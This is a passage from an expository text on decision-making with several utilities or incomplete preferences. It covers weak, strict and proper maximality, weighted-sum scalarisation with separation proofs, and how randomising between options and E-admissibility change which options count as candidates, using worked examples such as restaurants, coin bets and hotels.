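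z₁ + 0.01z₂ ≥ 0 and 0.01z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0.

The change (0, 1), which leads from D to B and from F to A, gives 0.01 and 1. Both are positive, so the change lies in the interior of the cone. D and F are therefore no longer weakly maximal, which leaves A, B and C. A similar cone for three utilities also excludes E, even though u₃ is constant, because the change from E to B, (2, 2, 0), lies in the cone's interior.

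The wider cone also changes the stability example. Moving from q = (0, 1) to (1, 1 − 1/n) raises u₁ by 1 and lowers u₂ by 1/n, so q is excluded once n exceeds 100 and stays excluded in the limit. The exclusion begins at an exchange rate that the decision-maker has accepted, and weak maximality under a fixed cone remains closed and stable.

However, someone who refuses every exchange rate can't use this method. The wider cone can also rule out every option. In an example of Weidner's, restated for utilities, the available vectors are those on or below the curve u₂ = 1/u₁, with u₁ positive on the curve. Every vector on the curve is maximal. But moving from (1, 1) to (1000, 0.001) gains 999 on u₁ and loses less than 1 on u₂, and moving further along the curve gains even more while the loss never reaches 1. At any fixed exchange rate, a large enough move of this kind is worthwhile from every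 point on the curve, so none of them is properly maximal.

### A checklist

1. Look for ties. If no available option is ahead of another on some utilities and level with it on all the rest, the two notions give the same list.
2. For each utility, ask whether the decision-maker might act on it alone, or whether the person who holds it can block a change by being indifferent. Use weak maximality only if one of these is true of every utility.
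3. Check whether several options share the top value of some utility. Weak maximality will permit all of them, however badly they do on the others.
4. If the utilities are estimates, or a proof depends on limits, find the weakly maximal options first. Before choosing, remove any option that another improves on at no cost.
5. If the decision-maker will accept even a very small exchange rate, widen the cone and use weak maximality with that.
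6. If no option is strictly maximal, don't treat the weak list as a substitute. With the points (x, 1), every option on the weak list has a better one available, and the decision-maker has to settle how close to x = 1 is close enough.

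## Find the candidates by weighting the utilities

Testing options one at a time is slow when there are many, and a decision-maker who can choose lotteries has infinitely many to test. We can find candidates directly by choosing a weight for each utility, adding up each option's weighted utilities, and keeping the options with the highest total. This is the most common form of scalarisation, which replaces the vector of utilities with a single number. Different weights can give different candidates.

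For a weight vector w, let w·y be the weighted total w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … of the utility vector y. The weights should come from the dual cone of K, because any others would give a negative total to some change that the decision-maker accepts. We call weights *admissible* if they belong to the dual cone and are not all zero, and *positive* if w·z is above zero for every non-zero z in K. Under the default cone, admissible weights have no negative component, and positive weights have every component above zero.

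When K has an interior, three results connect the weights to the two notions:

- An option with the highest total under some admissible weights is weakly K-maximal.
- An option with the highest total under some positive weights is K-maximal.
- If Y − K is convex, every weakly K-maximal option has the highest total under some admissible weights.

Y − K is the set of vectors v for which some available vector is at least as good as v. Ivanov (2025), in *Multiobjective Programming and Weighting Scalar Problem*, credits Arthur Geoffrion with the result that admissible weights give weakly maximal options. Rudloff and Ulus use this result and its converse to compute the prices at which an investor with incomplete preferences would buy or sell an asset.

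### Why the highest total is enough

Suppose y has the highest total under positive weights w. If some vector y + z were available, with z a non-zero element of K, its total would be w·y + w·z, which is higher than w·y. So no such vector is available.

The same argument works for admissible weights and weak maximality, because w·z is positive for every z in the interior of K. It cannot be negative, because w belongs to the dual cone. If it were zero, we could subtract a small multiple of w from z and stay inside K, since z is an interior vector. But the weighted total of the new vector would be negative, which is impossible when w is in the dual cone.

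Admissible weights do not guarantee strict maximality. The weights (1, 0) give A and F the same total, 4, although A is better than F on u₂. The NTNU notes prove that an option is K-maximal if its vector is the only available one with the highest total under admissible weights, since any improvement on it would have at least as high a total. For example, C alone has the highest total under the weights (0, 1), so it is maximal even though these weights ignore u₁.

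### The separation proof

To prove the converse, suppose that y is weakly K-maximal and that Y − K is convex.

1. The sets y + int K and Y − K have no vector in common. If y + z = v − k, with z in the interior of K, v in Y and k in K, then v = y + (z + k). An interior vector plus a member of K is an interior vector, so v would lie in y + int K. Weak maximality forbids this.
2. Both sets are convex, and neither is empty. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some hyperplane therefore runs between them (with two utilities, it is a straight line). So there are a non-zero vector w and a number α such that w·a ≤ α for every a in Y − K, and w·b ≥ α for every b in y + int K.
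3. The vector w is admissible. If z is an interior vector of K, so is sz for every s > 0, and step 2 gives w·y + s(w·z) ≥ α. If w·z were negative, this would fail for large s. So w·z is at least zero for every interior vector, and also for every other element of K, because each is a limit of interior vectors.
4. As s shrinks to zero, the inequality in step 3 becomes w·y ≥ α. Every available vector v belongs to Y − K, so w·v ≤ α ≤ w·y, and y has the highest total.

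The proof uses the convexity of Y − K only in step 2. Without convexity, the hyperplane in that step may not exist, and weights can miss some weakly maximal options, as the next section explains. Convexity of Y − K is a weaker requirement than convexity of Y. For example, the points on a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) do not form a convex set, but the region below and to the left of them is convex. Y − K is also convex under the default cone whenever the set of options is convex and the utilities are concave.

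Step 2 also needs K to have an interior, since otherwise y + int K is empty and there is nothing to separate. If weak maximality is defined by the intrinsic core, we have to require that the weights give at least one element of K a total above zero. The committee from an earlier section, which accepts only equal gains for both members, shows why. Its cone is the ray through (1, 1), and the dual cone includes the weights (1, −1), which give every element of the ray a total of zero. If only B and E are available, they tie under these weights, although B gives each member two more points than E.

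### Weights for the six options

Suppose the decision-maker can choose any lottery over the six options, so the available vectors fill the pentagon with corners A, B, C, E and F. Let u₁ have weight t and u₂ have weight 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 + 3t | 3 | 4 − 3t | 2 + t | 1 | 4t |
| t = 0 | 1 | 3 | **4** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| t = 1/3 | 2 | **3** | **3** | 2⅓ | 1 | 1⅓ |
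| t = 1/2 | 2½ | **3** | 2½ | 2½ | 1 | 2 |
| t = 2/3 | **3** | **3** | 2 | 2⅔ | 1 | 2⅔ |
| t = 1 | **4** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | **4** |

C has the highest total for t up to 1/3, B from 1/3 to 2/3, and A from 2/3 upwards. F ties with A only at t = 1. A lottery's total is the average of its options' totals, so a lottery has the highest total only if every option it mixes does.

The weakly maximal lotteries are therefore those between C and B, between B and A, and between A and F. Values of t strictly between 0 and 1 give only the first two edges, which together contain exactly the strictly maximal lotteries. Setting t = 1 adds the lotteries between A and F, all of which are worse than A except A itself.

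D never has the highest total. It is weakly maximal among the six options, but not once lotteries are available, because a lottery that gives A with a small probability and B otherwise beats D on both utilities.

Under the wider cone, neither utility has more than twice the weight of the other, so t runs from 1/3 to 2/3. B has the highest total throughout this range, tied only with A at 2/3 and with C at 1/3. This agrees with the earlier result that B is maximal under this cone while A and C are only weakly maximal.

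Ties like these are rare. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove that for almost every choice of positive weights, all the options with the highest total have the same utility vector. Their result holds for any set of options, and with two utilities there are at most countably many exceptions. In the example, the highest total is 4 − 3t up to t = 1/3, 3 from there to t = 2/3, and 1 + 3t after that. Two different vectors tie only at t = 1/3 and t = 2/3, where the graph of the highest total bends.

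Someone who picks weights at random will find A, B and C but almost never a lottery between two of them. To find the maximal lotteries as well, they have to find weights at which two options tie, then mix those two. Not every mixture of two candidates is maximal, since a coin toss between A and C is worse than B.

### Finding the weights for a given option

We can also start from an option and look for weights that select it. Suppose the options are the numbers x on a line, with u₁ = −x² and u₂ = −(x − 1)², so u₁ is highest at 0 and u₂ at 1. At x = ¼, moving right lowers u₁ at a rate of ½ and raises u₂ at a rate of 1½. These rates cancel if u₁ has three times the weight of u₂, and with weights of ¾ and ¼ the weighted sum is highest at x = ¼.

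This works because the utilities are concave. Without concavity, weights that cancel the rates of change at an option might identify only a local maximum, or even a minimum. Ivanov proves that the weights found this way always give the option the highest total if and only if the utilities are invex (with the signs reversed, since Ivanov minimises). This means that, for any two options x and y, there is a single direction η such that uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x) ≤ ∇uᵢ(x)·η for every i. Concave utilities meet this condition with η = y − x. A 1999 paper had stated the equivalence, but Ivanov found an error in its proof and gave a correct one.

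### Why strict maximality has no equally exact rule

For convex sets, admissible weights give exactly the weakly maximal options. Positive weights can miss some strictly maximal options, although for lotteries over the six options they give exactly the strictly maximal ones.

Suppose the available vectors fill a quarter disc, so that u₁ and u₂ are at least 0 and u₁² + u₂² is at most 1. The vector (1, 0) is maximal because it is the only one with u₁ as high as 1. If both weights are positive, the vector with the highest weighted total is the point of the arc in the direction of the weight vector, where u₂ is above 0, so only the weights (1, 0) select (1, 0).

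Also accepting any option that alone has the highest total under some admissible weights would include (1, 0) on the quarter disc, but this rule fails on another set. Put the quarter disc on top of a unit square, so that the right-hand edge runs straight up from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and then curves left to (0, 2). The vector (1, 1) is maximal, but (1, ½) is not, since (1, 1) is better. Both have the highest total under the weights (1, 0) and under no other admissible weights, so no rule based only on which weights select a vector can distinguish them. Evren constructs a set of this kind from lotteries over only three outcomes.

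To find exactly the maximal vectors, a rule has to apply weights more than once. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) prove that a utility vector is maximal if and only if a finite sequence of weighted maximisations selects it, each carried out among the vectors that tied in the one before. Some weights can be zero at first, but eventually all must be positive. On the square with the quarter disc, the weights (1, 0) select the whole right-hand side, and equal weights then select only (1, 1).

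The difficulty disappears when the set of options is convex and every utility is strictly concave, because weak and strict maximality then agree, as the previous section explained. Evren points out that this is why the textbook method of maximising a weighted sum of consumers' utilities works so well, even when some consumers have zero weight. In decisions about lotteries, the two notions can still differ.

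### Proper maximality

The point (1, 0) stands out on the quarter disc because the decision-maker gives up little u₁ to leave it. Moving along the arc from there by an angle θ raises u₂ by sin θ and lowers u₁ by 1 − cos θ.

| Angle | Gain on u₂ | Loss on u₁ | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4794 | 0.1224 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.0998 | 0.0050 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.00005 | 200 |

The ratio of the gain in u₂ to the loss in u₁ grows without bound as the angle shrinks, so (1, 0) never maximises a weighted sum with positive weights. Even if u₁ has 100 times the weight of u₂, moving by an angle of 0.01 raises the sum, because the gain is 200 times the loss.

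Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1968, proposed a stricter definition to exclude such cases. In the terms used here, a maximal option x is properly maximal if there is a number M with the following property. Whenever an option y is higher than x on some utility i, there is a utility j on which y is lower than x, and

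uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x) ≤ M (uⱼ(x) − uⱼ(y)).

So every gain comes with a loss of at least 1/M times that gain on some other utility. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* explains that, with two utilities, the properly maximal points are those where the slope of the frontier is neither zero nor infinite. On the quarter disc, that excludes only (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Letting j depend on y makes a difference when there are three or more utilities. *KKT conditions for optimization with generalized invex fuzzy functions* (2026) instead fixes one j for each i and applies the bound only to options that are lower on that j. Suppose the candidate is (0, 0, 0) and the alternatives are (1, 0, −1/n) for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Each alternative gains 1 on u₁ and loses only 1/n on u₃, so the ratio of gain to loss is unbounded and the candidate is not properly maximal in Geoffrion's sense. But it satisfies the paper's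 version, because we can take j = 2 for gains on u₁, and no alternative is lower on u₂.

#### Positive weights limit the trade-offs

Geoffrion proved that any option with the highest total under positive weights is properly maximal. Suppose x is such an option, there are m utilities, and y gains g over x on utility i. Since y's weighted total is no higher than x's, its weighted losses must add up to at least wᵢg. They fall on at most m − 1 utilities, so on some utility j the weighted loss is at least wᵢg/(m − 1). The gain is therefore at most (m − 1)wⱼ/wᵢ times the loss on j.

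The largest value of (m − 1)wⱼ/wᵢ over all pairs of utilities thus serves as M. *Approximations for Pareto and Proper Pareto solutions and their KKT conditions* (2019) uses the same bound for approximately optimal solutions. A decision-maker can also choose the largest acceptable M first and then limit the weights to match. For example, with two utilities and a largest acceptable M of 10, they can keep t from 1/11 to 10/11, so that neither weight is more than ten times the other.

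#### The exact rule for proper maximality

When Y − K is convex, the converse also holds, so positive weights give exactly the properly maximal options. Weidner reports that under the default cone, Geoffrion's definition is equivalent to Henig's, so a properly maximal option is weakly maximal under some convex cone H whose interior contains every non-zero element of K. Y − H is convex because it equals (Y − K) − H, and both Y − K and H are convex. The separation proof applied to H then gives weights that are admissible for H. The weighted total is above zero everywhere in the interior of H, and therefore at every non-zero element of K, so the weights are positive.

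Every properly maximal option is strictly maximal, and every strictly maximal option is weakly maximal. For a convex set, weights describe the properly maximal and weakly maximal options exactly.

### How much positive weights miss

In 1953, Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved that if Y is compact and convex, every maximal vector is a limit of vectors that positive weights select. On the quarter disc, for example, the vectors on the arc at angles 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on approach (1, 0), and positive weights select each of them. Daniilidis and colleagues explain that, in economic terms, allocations supported by a system of prices come arbitrarily close to every optimal allocation.

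Their sketch of the proof uses wider cones again:

1. Let x be a maximal vector, and take a sequence of ever narrower cones whose interiors contain every non-zero element of K and which have only K in common.
2. For each cone, choose a vector that is maximal under that cone from among the available vectors that are at least as good as x under it. Since Y is compact, there is one.
3. As the cones narrow, the set of available vectors at least as good as x shrinks to x itself, so the chosen vectors converge to x.
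4. Each chosen vector is maximal under a cone with an interior, so the separation proof gives weights for it. Because the cone is wider than K, the weights are positive.

Suppose the earlier cone represents someone who would give up 0.01 of either utility to gain a full point of the other. Every vector in the quarter disc that is at least as good as (1, 0) under this cone is within 0.02 of it, so the replacement is too. With a rate of 0.001, the bound falls to 0.002.

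Weidner gives a version of the theorem that needs no convexity. If Y is closed and contains at least one properly maximal vector, then every maximal vector is a limit of properly maximal ones. But if Y − K is not convex, positive weights may not select all the properly maximal vectors.

An option nearly indistinguishable from (1, 0) is good enough for most practical purposes, but the theorem does not give a way to list the maximal options exactly. Evren objects that a limit of maximal options may not be maximal, as with the solid in the previous section, so we cannot just add all the limits. Evren also points out that weighting can miss many maximal options, even though each is close to one it finds.

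#### Infinitely many utilities

Daniilidis and colleagues show that the theorem can fail when there are infinitely many utilities. In one counterexample, the options are lists of utilities u₁, u₂, u₃, … whose squares have a finite sum, and the available lists near zero are those in which uₙ² ≤ −u₁ for every n ≥ 2. The zero list is maximal, because raising any other utility requires lowering u₁. But lowering u₁ by a small amount a allows u₂ to rise by √a, which is much larger than a, so no positive weights select the zero list.

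On the quarter disc, we could approach (1, 0) through other maximal vectors, but here the zero list is an isolated maximal vector, with no others near it. Any other list near zero has u₁ below 0, and its later utilities tend to zero, so we can always raise one far enough along the list without breaking the constraint. Daniilidis and colleagues attribute this to the default cone in this space having no bounded base. The theorem holds for sets like theirs if the ordering cone has a bounded base.

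### When positive weights miss nothing

A set is polyhedral if finitely many linear inequalities define it. The pentagon is polyhedral, and so is the set of utility vectors of lotteries over finitely many options when there are finitely many utilities. If the set is polyhedral, every maximal vector maximises a weighted sum of the utilities for some choice of positive weights. Evren credits this result, for polyhedral sets of lotteries, to Aumann's papers of 1962 and 1964.

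Trade-offs can grow without bound only if the directions in which we can move from y have a limit that is a pure improvement. At (1, 0) on the quarter disc, the directions along the arc approach (0, 1), although no available vector lies in exactly that direction. On a polyhedral set, every limit of available directions is itself available, so a limit that was a pure improvement would lead to a better available vector, and y would not be maximal. Every maximal vector is therefore properly maximal, and since the set is convex, some positive weights select it.

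The decision-maker with the six options can therefore find every strictly maximal lottery using only values of t strictly between 0 and 1. Adding t = 0 and t = 1 gives all the weakly maximal ones.

### Sets of utility functions

Representing an incomplete preference over lotteries may require infinitely many utility functions, and Evren's Proposition 1 extends the exact rule for weak maximality to this case. Suppose U is a compact, convex set of utility functions, and one lottery is preferred to another exactly when every function in U gives it a strictly higher expected utility. Let L be a convex set of available lotteries. A lottery in L is maximal if and only if it has the highest expected utility in L under at least one function in U. If U is not convex, we also have to include weighted averages of its functions and the limits of such averages.

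The proof is a separation argument that uses a probability distribution over U instead of the weight vector. Let p be a maximal lottery. For each q in L, we record the expected utility of q minus that of p under every function in U.

1. Since L is convex and expected utility is linear, these records form a convex set.
2. Since p is maximal, no record is positive for every function in U.
3. Since U is compact, any record that is positive for every function has a smallest value above zero, and it stays positive if we change it slightly. The everywhere-positive records therefore form an open convex set, which does the job that the interior of K did before.
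4. Separating the two sets gives a probability distribution over U under which no lottery's average lead over p is above zero. Averaging the functions in U by this distribution gives a single utility function, and p has the highest expected utility under it.

Evren also applies the result to social planning, where a change is an improvement only if everyone strictly prefers it. If each person has their own set of utility functions, the maximal lotteries are those that maximise a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

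#### Utilities that ignore a strict preference

The rule stops being exact if a function in the set gives the same expected utility to two lotteries that the decision-maker ranks, as u₁ does with A and F under Pareto strict preference. Evren gives an example with two utilities in which this problem and the opposite one both occur.

A consumer can buy amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃ of three goods, up to a total of 4, and has two utilities, u = √((x₁ + x₂)x₃) and v = 2√(x₁x₂). The maximum of u is 2, and every bundle with x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 2 reaches it. Of these bundles, only (1, 1, 2) is maximal under Pareto strict preference, because it has v = 2 and the others have less.

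Maximising u therefore returns bundles that are not maximal. But maximising a weighted sum in which both u and v have positive weight never returns (1, 1, 2). Moving 0.1 of the budget from the third good to the other two, to reach (1.05, 1.05, 1.9), raises v by 0.1 and lowers u by only 0.0025. The ratio of the gain in v to the loss in u is even higher for smaller moves, as it is near (1, 0) on the quarter disc.

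#### Sets of utilities that are not compact

We can still miss maximal lotteries if we try to avoid the problem by using only the averages strictly between u₁ and u₂. These averages respect every Pareto strict preference, but their set is not compact, as an earlier section showed. If the vectors of the available lotteries fill the quarter disc, the lottery at (1, 0) is maximal but does not have the highest expected utility under any of these averages.

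With infinitely many outcomes, weighting the utilities can miss far more candidates. In Evren's example, the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, and U contains every continuous utility function with u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and values between −2 and 2. U is not compact, because its functions can be arbitrarily steep. The uniform lottery spreads probability evenly over all the outcomes.

The uniform lottery is maximal. For any other lottery q, there is a closed set of outcomes, excluding 0 and 1, to which the uniform lottery gives more probability than q does. Some function in U equals 2 on that set and 1 almost everywhere else, and it gives the uniform lottery a higher expected utility than q.

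Yet the uniform lottery does not maximise expected utility for any function in U. A lottery maximises expected utility among all lotteries only if it puts all its probability on outcomes with the highest utility. The uniform lottery puts some probability on every interval, so it could do this for a continuous function only if that function were constant. No function in U is constant, since u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1.

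Evren proves that every lottery has maximal lotteries of this kind arbitrarily close to it. The lotteries that functions respecting every strict preference do select also come arbitrarily close to every lottery. Adding all the limits of these selected lotteries would therefore add every lottery, including those with more than a 50% chance of outcome 0. Those lotteries are worse than getting outcome 1 for certain, because their expected utility is always below 1, given that no outcome has a utility above 2.

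## Check whether options can be randomised

D stops being weakly maximal once the decision-maker can choose by lottery. For example, a lottery with a 0.4 chance of A and a 0.6 chance of B has an expected utility of 0.4·4 + 0.6·3 = 3.4 on u₁ and 0.4·1 + 0.6·3 = 2.2 on u₂, which is better than D's (3, 2) on both. A chance p of A gives the vector (3 + p, 3 − 2p), so any p strictly between 0 and ½ works.

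Allowing lotteries replaces Y with its convex hull, so each option is compared with more alternatives and some may no longer be maximal. F remains weakly maximal because no lottery can average more than 4 on u₁.

Allowing lotteries can shrink the strict list too. Suppose a seventh option, G, is worth (2, 3.2). No other option is at least as high on both utilities, so G is strictly maximal. But a lottery with a 0.6 chance of B and a 0.4 chance of C is worth (2.2, 3.4), which is higher than G on both, so G is no longer strictly maximal once lotteries are allowed. With complete preferences this never happens, because a lottery's expected utility is an average and cannot exceed that of its best option.

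### Three restaurants

Evren gives an example based on one in Nehring (1997), *Rational choice and revealed preference without binariness*. Klaus, an academic, has to book a restaurant for a visiting speaker and doesn't know whether she prefers vegetarian food or meat. One restaurant specialises in vegetarian dishes, one in meat, and one serves both at a lower quality.

| | Vegetarian | Mixed | Meat |
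|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if she prefers vegetarian food | 1 | e | 0 |
| Utility if she prefers meat | 0 | e | 1 |

Here e is above 0 but below ½. Klaus is indecisive between any two of the restaurants, so all three are maximal. But tossing a coin between the vegetarian and the meat restaurant has an expected value of ½ on both utilities, which is better than the mixed restaurant.

The condition that e is below ½ is stronger than it looks. On an expected utility scale, a guest finds the mixed restaurant exactly as good as a lottery that gives her favourite restaurant with probability e and the other specialist otherwise. If she would rather have a mediocre meal for certain than an even chance of the wrong restaurant, e is above ½. Then no lottery beats the mixed restaurant, because a lottery between the other two can't exceed ½ on both utilities.

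The verdict therefore depends on the numerical scales, which pairwise comparison under the default cone does not use. If the utilities were only ratings, we could take their square roots, which would leave 0 and 1 unchanged but raise an e of 0.4 to 0.63, so the coin toss would no longer win. D fails however we stretch the two scales, because B with a small enough chance of A still beats it.

### Beaten by nothing, or best for someone

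The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule than maximality, called E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation"). An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of the probability distributions the decision-maker considers admissible. The rule also works for sets of utility functions. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that every E-admissible option is also maximal, meaning that no alternative is better under every distribution.

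A maximal option can be defended against each rival using a different admissible view, as D is with u₁ and u₂, but an E-admissible option must be defensible against all its rivals using the same view. The mixed restaurant does better than the vegetarian one if the guest prefers meat, and better than the meat one if she prefers vegetarian food. But if we weight the two utilities by t and 1 − t, the two specialist restaurants score t and 1 − t, so at least one of them always scores ½ or more.

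Among the six options, A, B, C and F are E-admissible and D is not. Neither u₁ nor u₂ alone ranks B first, so B qualifies only because averages of the two utilities also count as admissible.

*Justifiable choice* (Heller 2012) applies this standard to choice under risk. In Evren's formulation, it is rational to choose an option from a menu only if the option is maximal in the menu's convex hull. Heller replaces the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference with a condition about mixtures. An option x is revealed inferior to y if the chooser never picks x when y is in the menu's convex hull. The condition requires the chooser to be willing to pick any option on the menu that is not revealed inferior to something in the hull. Together with the other expected utility axioms, this yields a unique convex set of utilities, and the chooser is willing to pick an option if and only if it is best under one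 of them. Heller describes these utilities as justifications, and an irrelevant detail of the situation may determine which one the chooser uses.

*Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) models a decision-maker who uses their own preference to pick among the options that at least one acceptable preference would rank first. For example, someone who wants to eat near home could book the nearest restaurant only if they could defend it as the best choice for the guest.

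E-admissibility sacrifices some consistency between choices from different sets of options. Klaus may book the mixed restaurant if only it and the vegetarian restaurant are open, or only it and the meat restaurant, but not if all three are open. A defender of pairwise comparison can ask why an option acceptable against each rival separately should become unacceptable against both. It does because Klaus can toss a coin between the two rivals only when both are open. Nehring studies preferences between a set of options and a single option, which can express directly that the two specialists together are better than the mixed restaurant, although neither is better alone.

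*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for each rule, so neither is merely an approximation to the other. The standard argument from sure losses does not favour either rule, because Schervish and colleagues prove that, under both, bets the decision-maker would definitely choose over not betting never add up to a certain loss.

### When the two rules agree

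The rules coincide when there are only two options, because each option has only one rival. They also coincide when the set of options is convex and the set of probability distributions is closed and convex. Schervish and colleagues credit this second result to Peter Walley, and it follows from the kind of separation argument used in the previous section.

For a short list, this means an option fails to be E-admissible exactly when some lottery over the list is better under every admissible distribution. Schervish and colleagues show that the lottery can be limited to E-admissible options. For instance, D is worse than a mixture of A and B under every admissible distribution.

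Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff on heads | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.35 | 4.1 |
| Payoff on tails | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.35 | −0.3 |
| Expected payoff at 28% | 1.12 | 2.88 | 2.28 | 2.30 | 2.35 | 0.93 |
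| Expected payoff at 70% | 2.80 | 1.20 | 2.70 | 1.25 | 2.35 | 2.78 |

Bet 5 is better than bet 4 at both ends of the range, and bet 1 is better than bet 6, so bets 1, 2, 3 and 5 are maximal. But bet 5 is never the best, because bet 2 is best when the chance of heads is below 40%, bet 3 between 40% and two thirds, and bet 1 above that. Taking bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than the 2.35 that bet 5 pays.

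Someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff in the range would still pick Bet 5, since its minimum of 2.35 is the highest of the six. If they could randomise, they would switch to the 20/80 lottery.

### What pairwise comparison cannot express

Walley's result needs the set of distributions to be closed, or another condition in its place. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three possible states in which the rules disagree even though lotteries are available. The probabilities of the first two states are p₁ and p₂.

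| Option | Payoffs in the three states | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| f₂ | 1, 0, 0 | p₁ |
| g | −1.8, 1.2, 0.2 | 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂ |

The decision-maker admits every distribution with p₁ ≤ ⅓ and p₂ ≤ 2p₁, except those on the edge p₂ = 2p₁ where p₁ is 0.2 or less. On the excluded part of the edge, g ties for the highest expected payoff. Everywhere else in the region, f₁ or f₂ has a higher expected payoff than g, so g is not E-admissible.

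Yet no lottery over f₁ and f₂ beats g under every admissible distribution. f₁ alone ties with g on the admissible part of the edge, and a lottery with any chance of f₂ does worse than g when the first state is unlikely enough. So g remains maximal even when lotteries are allowed.

If the decision-maker also admits the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the last excluded point on the edge, g becomes E-admissible because all three options are worth 0.2 there. No pairwise preference changes. For a preference to hold throughout the old set and fail only at this point, the two options would have to tie along the whole edge, but part of the edge was already in the set. So we can't tell from someone's pairwise preferences whether they admit (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), but we can tell from their choices among three options.

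This example matters little in practice, because few people could say whether they admit one particular distribution on a boundary. The disagreement can be larger when the set isn't convex. If u₁ and u₂ are admissible but their averages are not, B is not E-admissible, although no lottery over the six options beats it. Nau points out that when beliefs and tastes are both unsettled, the set of probability–utility pairs is typically not convex, so anyone who insists on an ordinary pair may reject options like B.

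### Whether the coin toss is available

Evren justifies using the convex hull by arguing that a decision-maker can always make the choice depend on a coin or a die. That is plausible for Klaus, who could toss a coin before he picks up the phone, but less so for a judge or a hospital board, who may have no authority to decide by lot. Randomising also requires that both options remain open until the coin lands and that the decision-maker abide by the result.

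If the toss is unavailable, the lottery is not an option, and comparing the listed options in pairs is the right way to test whether a better one is available.

### Whether the value before the toss should govern

If Klaus tosses a coin, he ends up with a booking he does not prefer to the mixed restaurant, whichever way it lands. Some philosophers conclude that the toss can't be better than the mixed restaurant either. They rely on the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) call this principle negative dominance in *Share the Sugar*.

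Tarsney and colleagues show that, given some background assumptions, incomparability makes negative dominance conflict with a weak form of the Pareto principle, under which a lottery is better if it gives some people a better prospect and everyone else an equally good one. The restaurant example illustrates the conflict if u₁ and u₂ belong to two diners who will both eat wherever Klaus books. Each diner prefers the toss to the mixed restaurant, so the toss is better under the Pareto principle, but negative dominance rules this out. Tarsney and colleagues take the conflict as an argument against incomparability.

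If negative dominance holds, the coin toss can't be exactly as good as a restaurant worth (½, ½) for certain, although their expected utilities are the same. That restaurant would be better than the mixed one, and the toss would not. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) shows that negative dominance conflicts with the independence axiom and develops a consistent theory that drops independence. Evren describes an earlier theory by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, in which a coin toss between two options can't be better than a third when all three are incomparable. In that theory, a preference for p over q typically disappears when both are mixed with a large enough chance of some third lottery.

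The case for negative dominance is weaker when the incompleteness is only ignorance. Klaus's guest has definite tastes, and whichever they are, one of the two specialists is better for her than the mixed restaurant, but Klaus doesn't know which. The toss gives her a better prospect in either case, so he has good reason to prefer it. There is no such unknown fact when Sen's Ashraf chooses between the two attacks, so negative dominance is harder to dismiss there.

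### People who dislike randomising

A decision-maker may dislike randomising enough to reverse the comparison. The lottery that beats D by the widest margin on both utilities gives a ⅓ chance of A and a ⅔ chance of B. It is worth (3⅓, 2⅓), which is ⅓ more than D on each utility. If randomising itself lowers both utilities by more than ⅓, no lottery is better than D. The corresponding margin for the mixed restaurant is ½ − e. A decision-maker who dislikes randomising violates the independence axiom, because they rank a lottery between two equally good options below either option.

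Danan (2010) argues in *Randomization vs. selection* that someone who randomises whenever they can't compare two options may lose money through a chain of decisions, and that they can avoid this by deliberately selecting one of the options. For example, a person who tosses a coin over each of the two swaps described earlier, from B⁺ to A and from A to B, has a one in four chance of ending up with B. This is a reason not to toss a coin at every impasse, but it doesn't count against the lottery over A and B, which the decision-maker takes because it is better than D.

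E-admissibility can also be defended without randomising. Toffano and Wilson (2020), in *Minimality and Comparison of Sets of Multi-Attribute Vectors*, consider a system that recommends hotels to a user whose weights it doesn't know. The hotels in Paris score (11, 1), (10, 4), (7, 5), (6, 6) and (4, 7) on two criteria, such as location and cleanliness. The user has said that they prefer (10, 4) to (11, 2), so the first criterion has at most ⅔ of the weight. This eliminates (11, 1). Among the rest, (7, 5) is maximal, but it is not the best under any remaining weights. (6, 6) is best only if the first criterion has exactly ⅓ of the weight, and then (10, 4) and (4, 7) are just as good. The system can therefore show only (10, 4) and (4, 7), because at least one of them is best whatever the user's weights are.

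This works because the user will know their own weights when they choose. Klaus, however, has to book before he knows his guest's tastes. If he won't toss a coin and e is 0.4, he can reasonably book the mixed restaurant, because it guarantees 0.4, while either specialist could turn out to be worth 0. The same argument doesn't justify choosing D, because B is at least as good as D on both utilities.

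### Running the check

1. Ask whether the decision-maker can and would choose by lottery, and whether the utilities are on an expected utility scale. If they are only ratings, averaging them means nothing.
2. Remove every option that another single option beats. It would also lose to a lottery. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) recommends starting from the maximal options in this way.
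3. For each remaining candidate y, find probabilities λₓ for the available options x that make s as large as possible, subject to Σₓ λₓuᵢ(x) ≥ yᵢ + s for every utility i. This is the weak test from earlier, applied to lotteries, and it takes one linear program per candidate.
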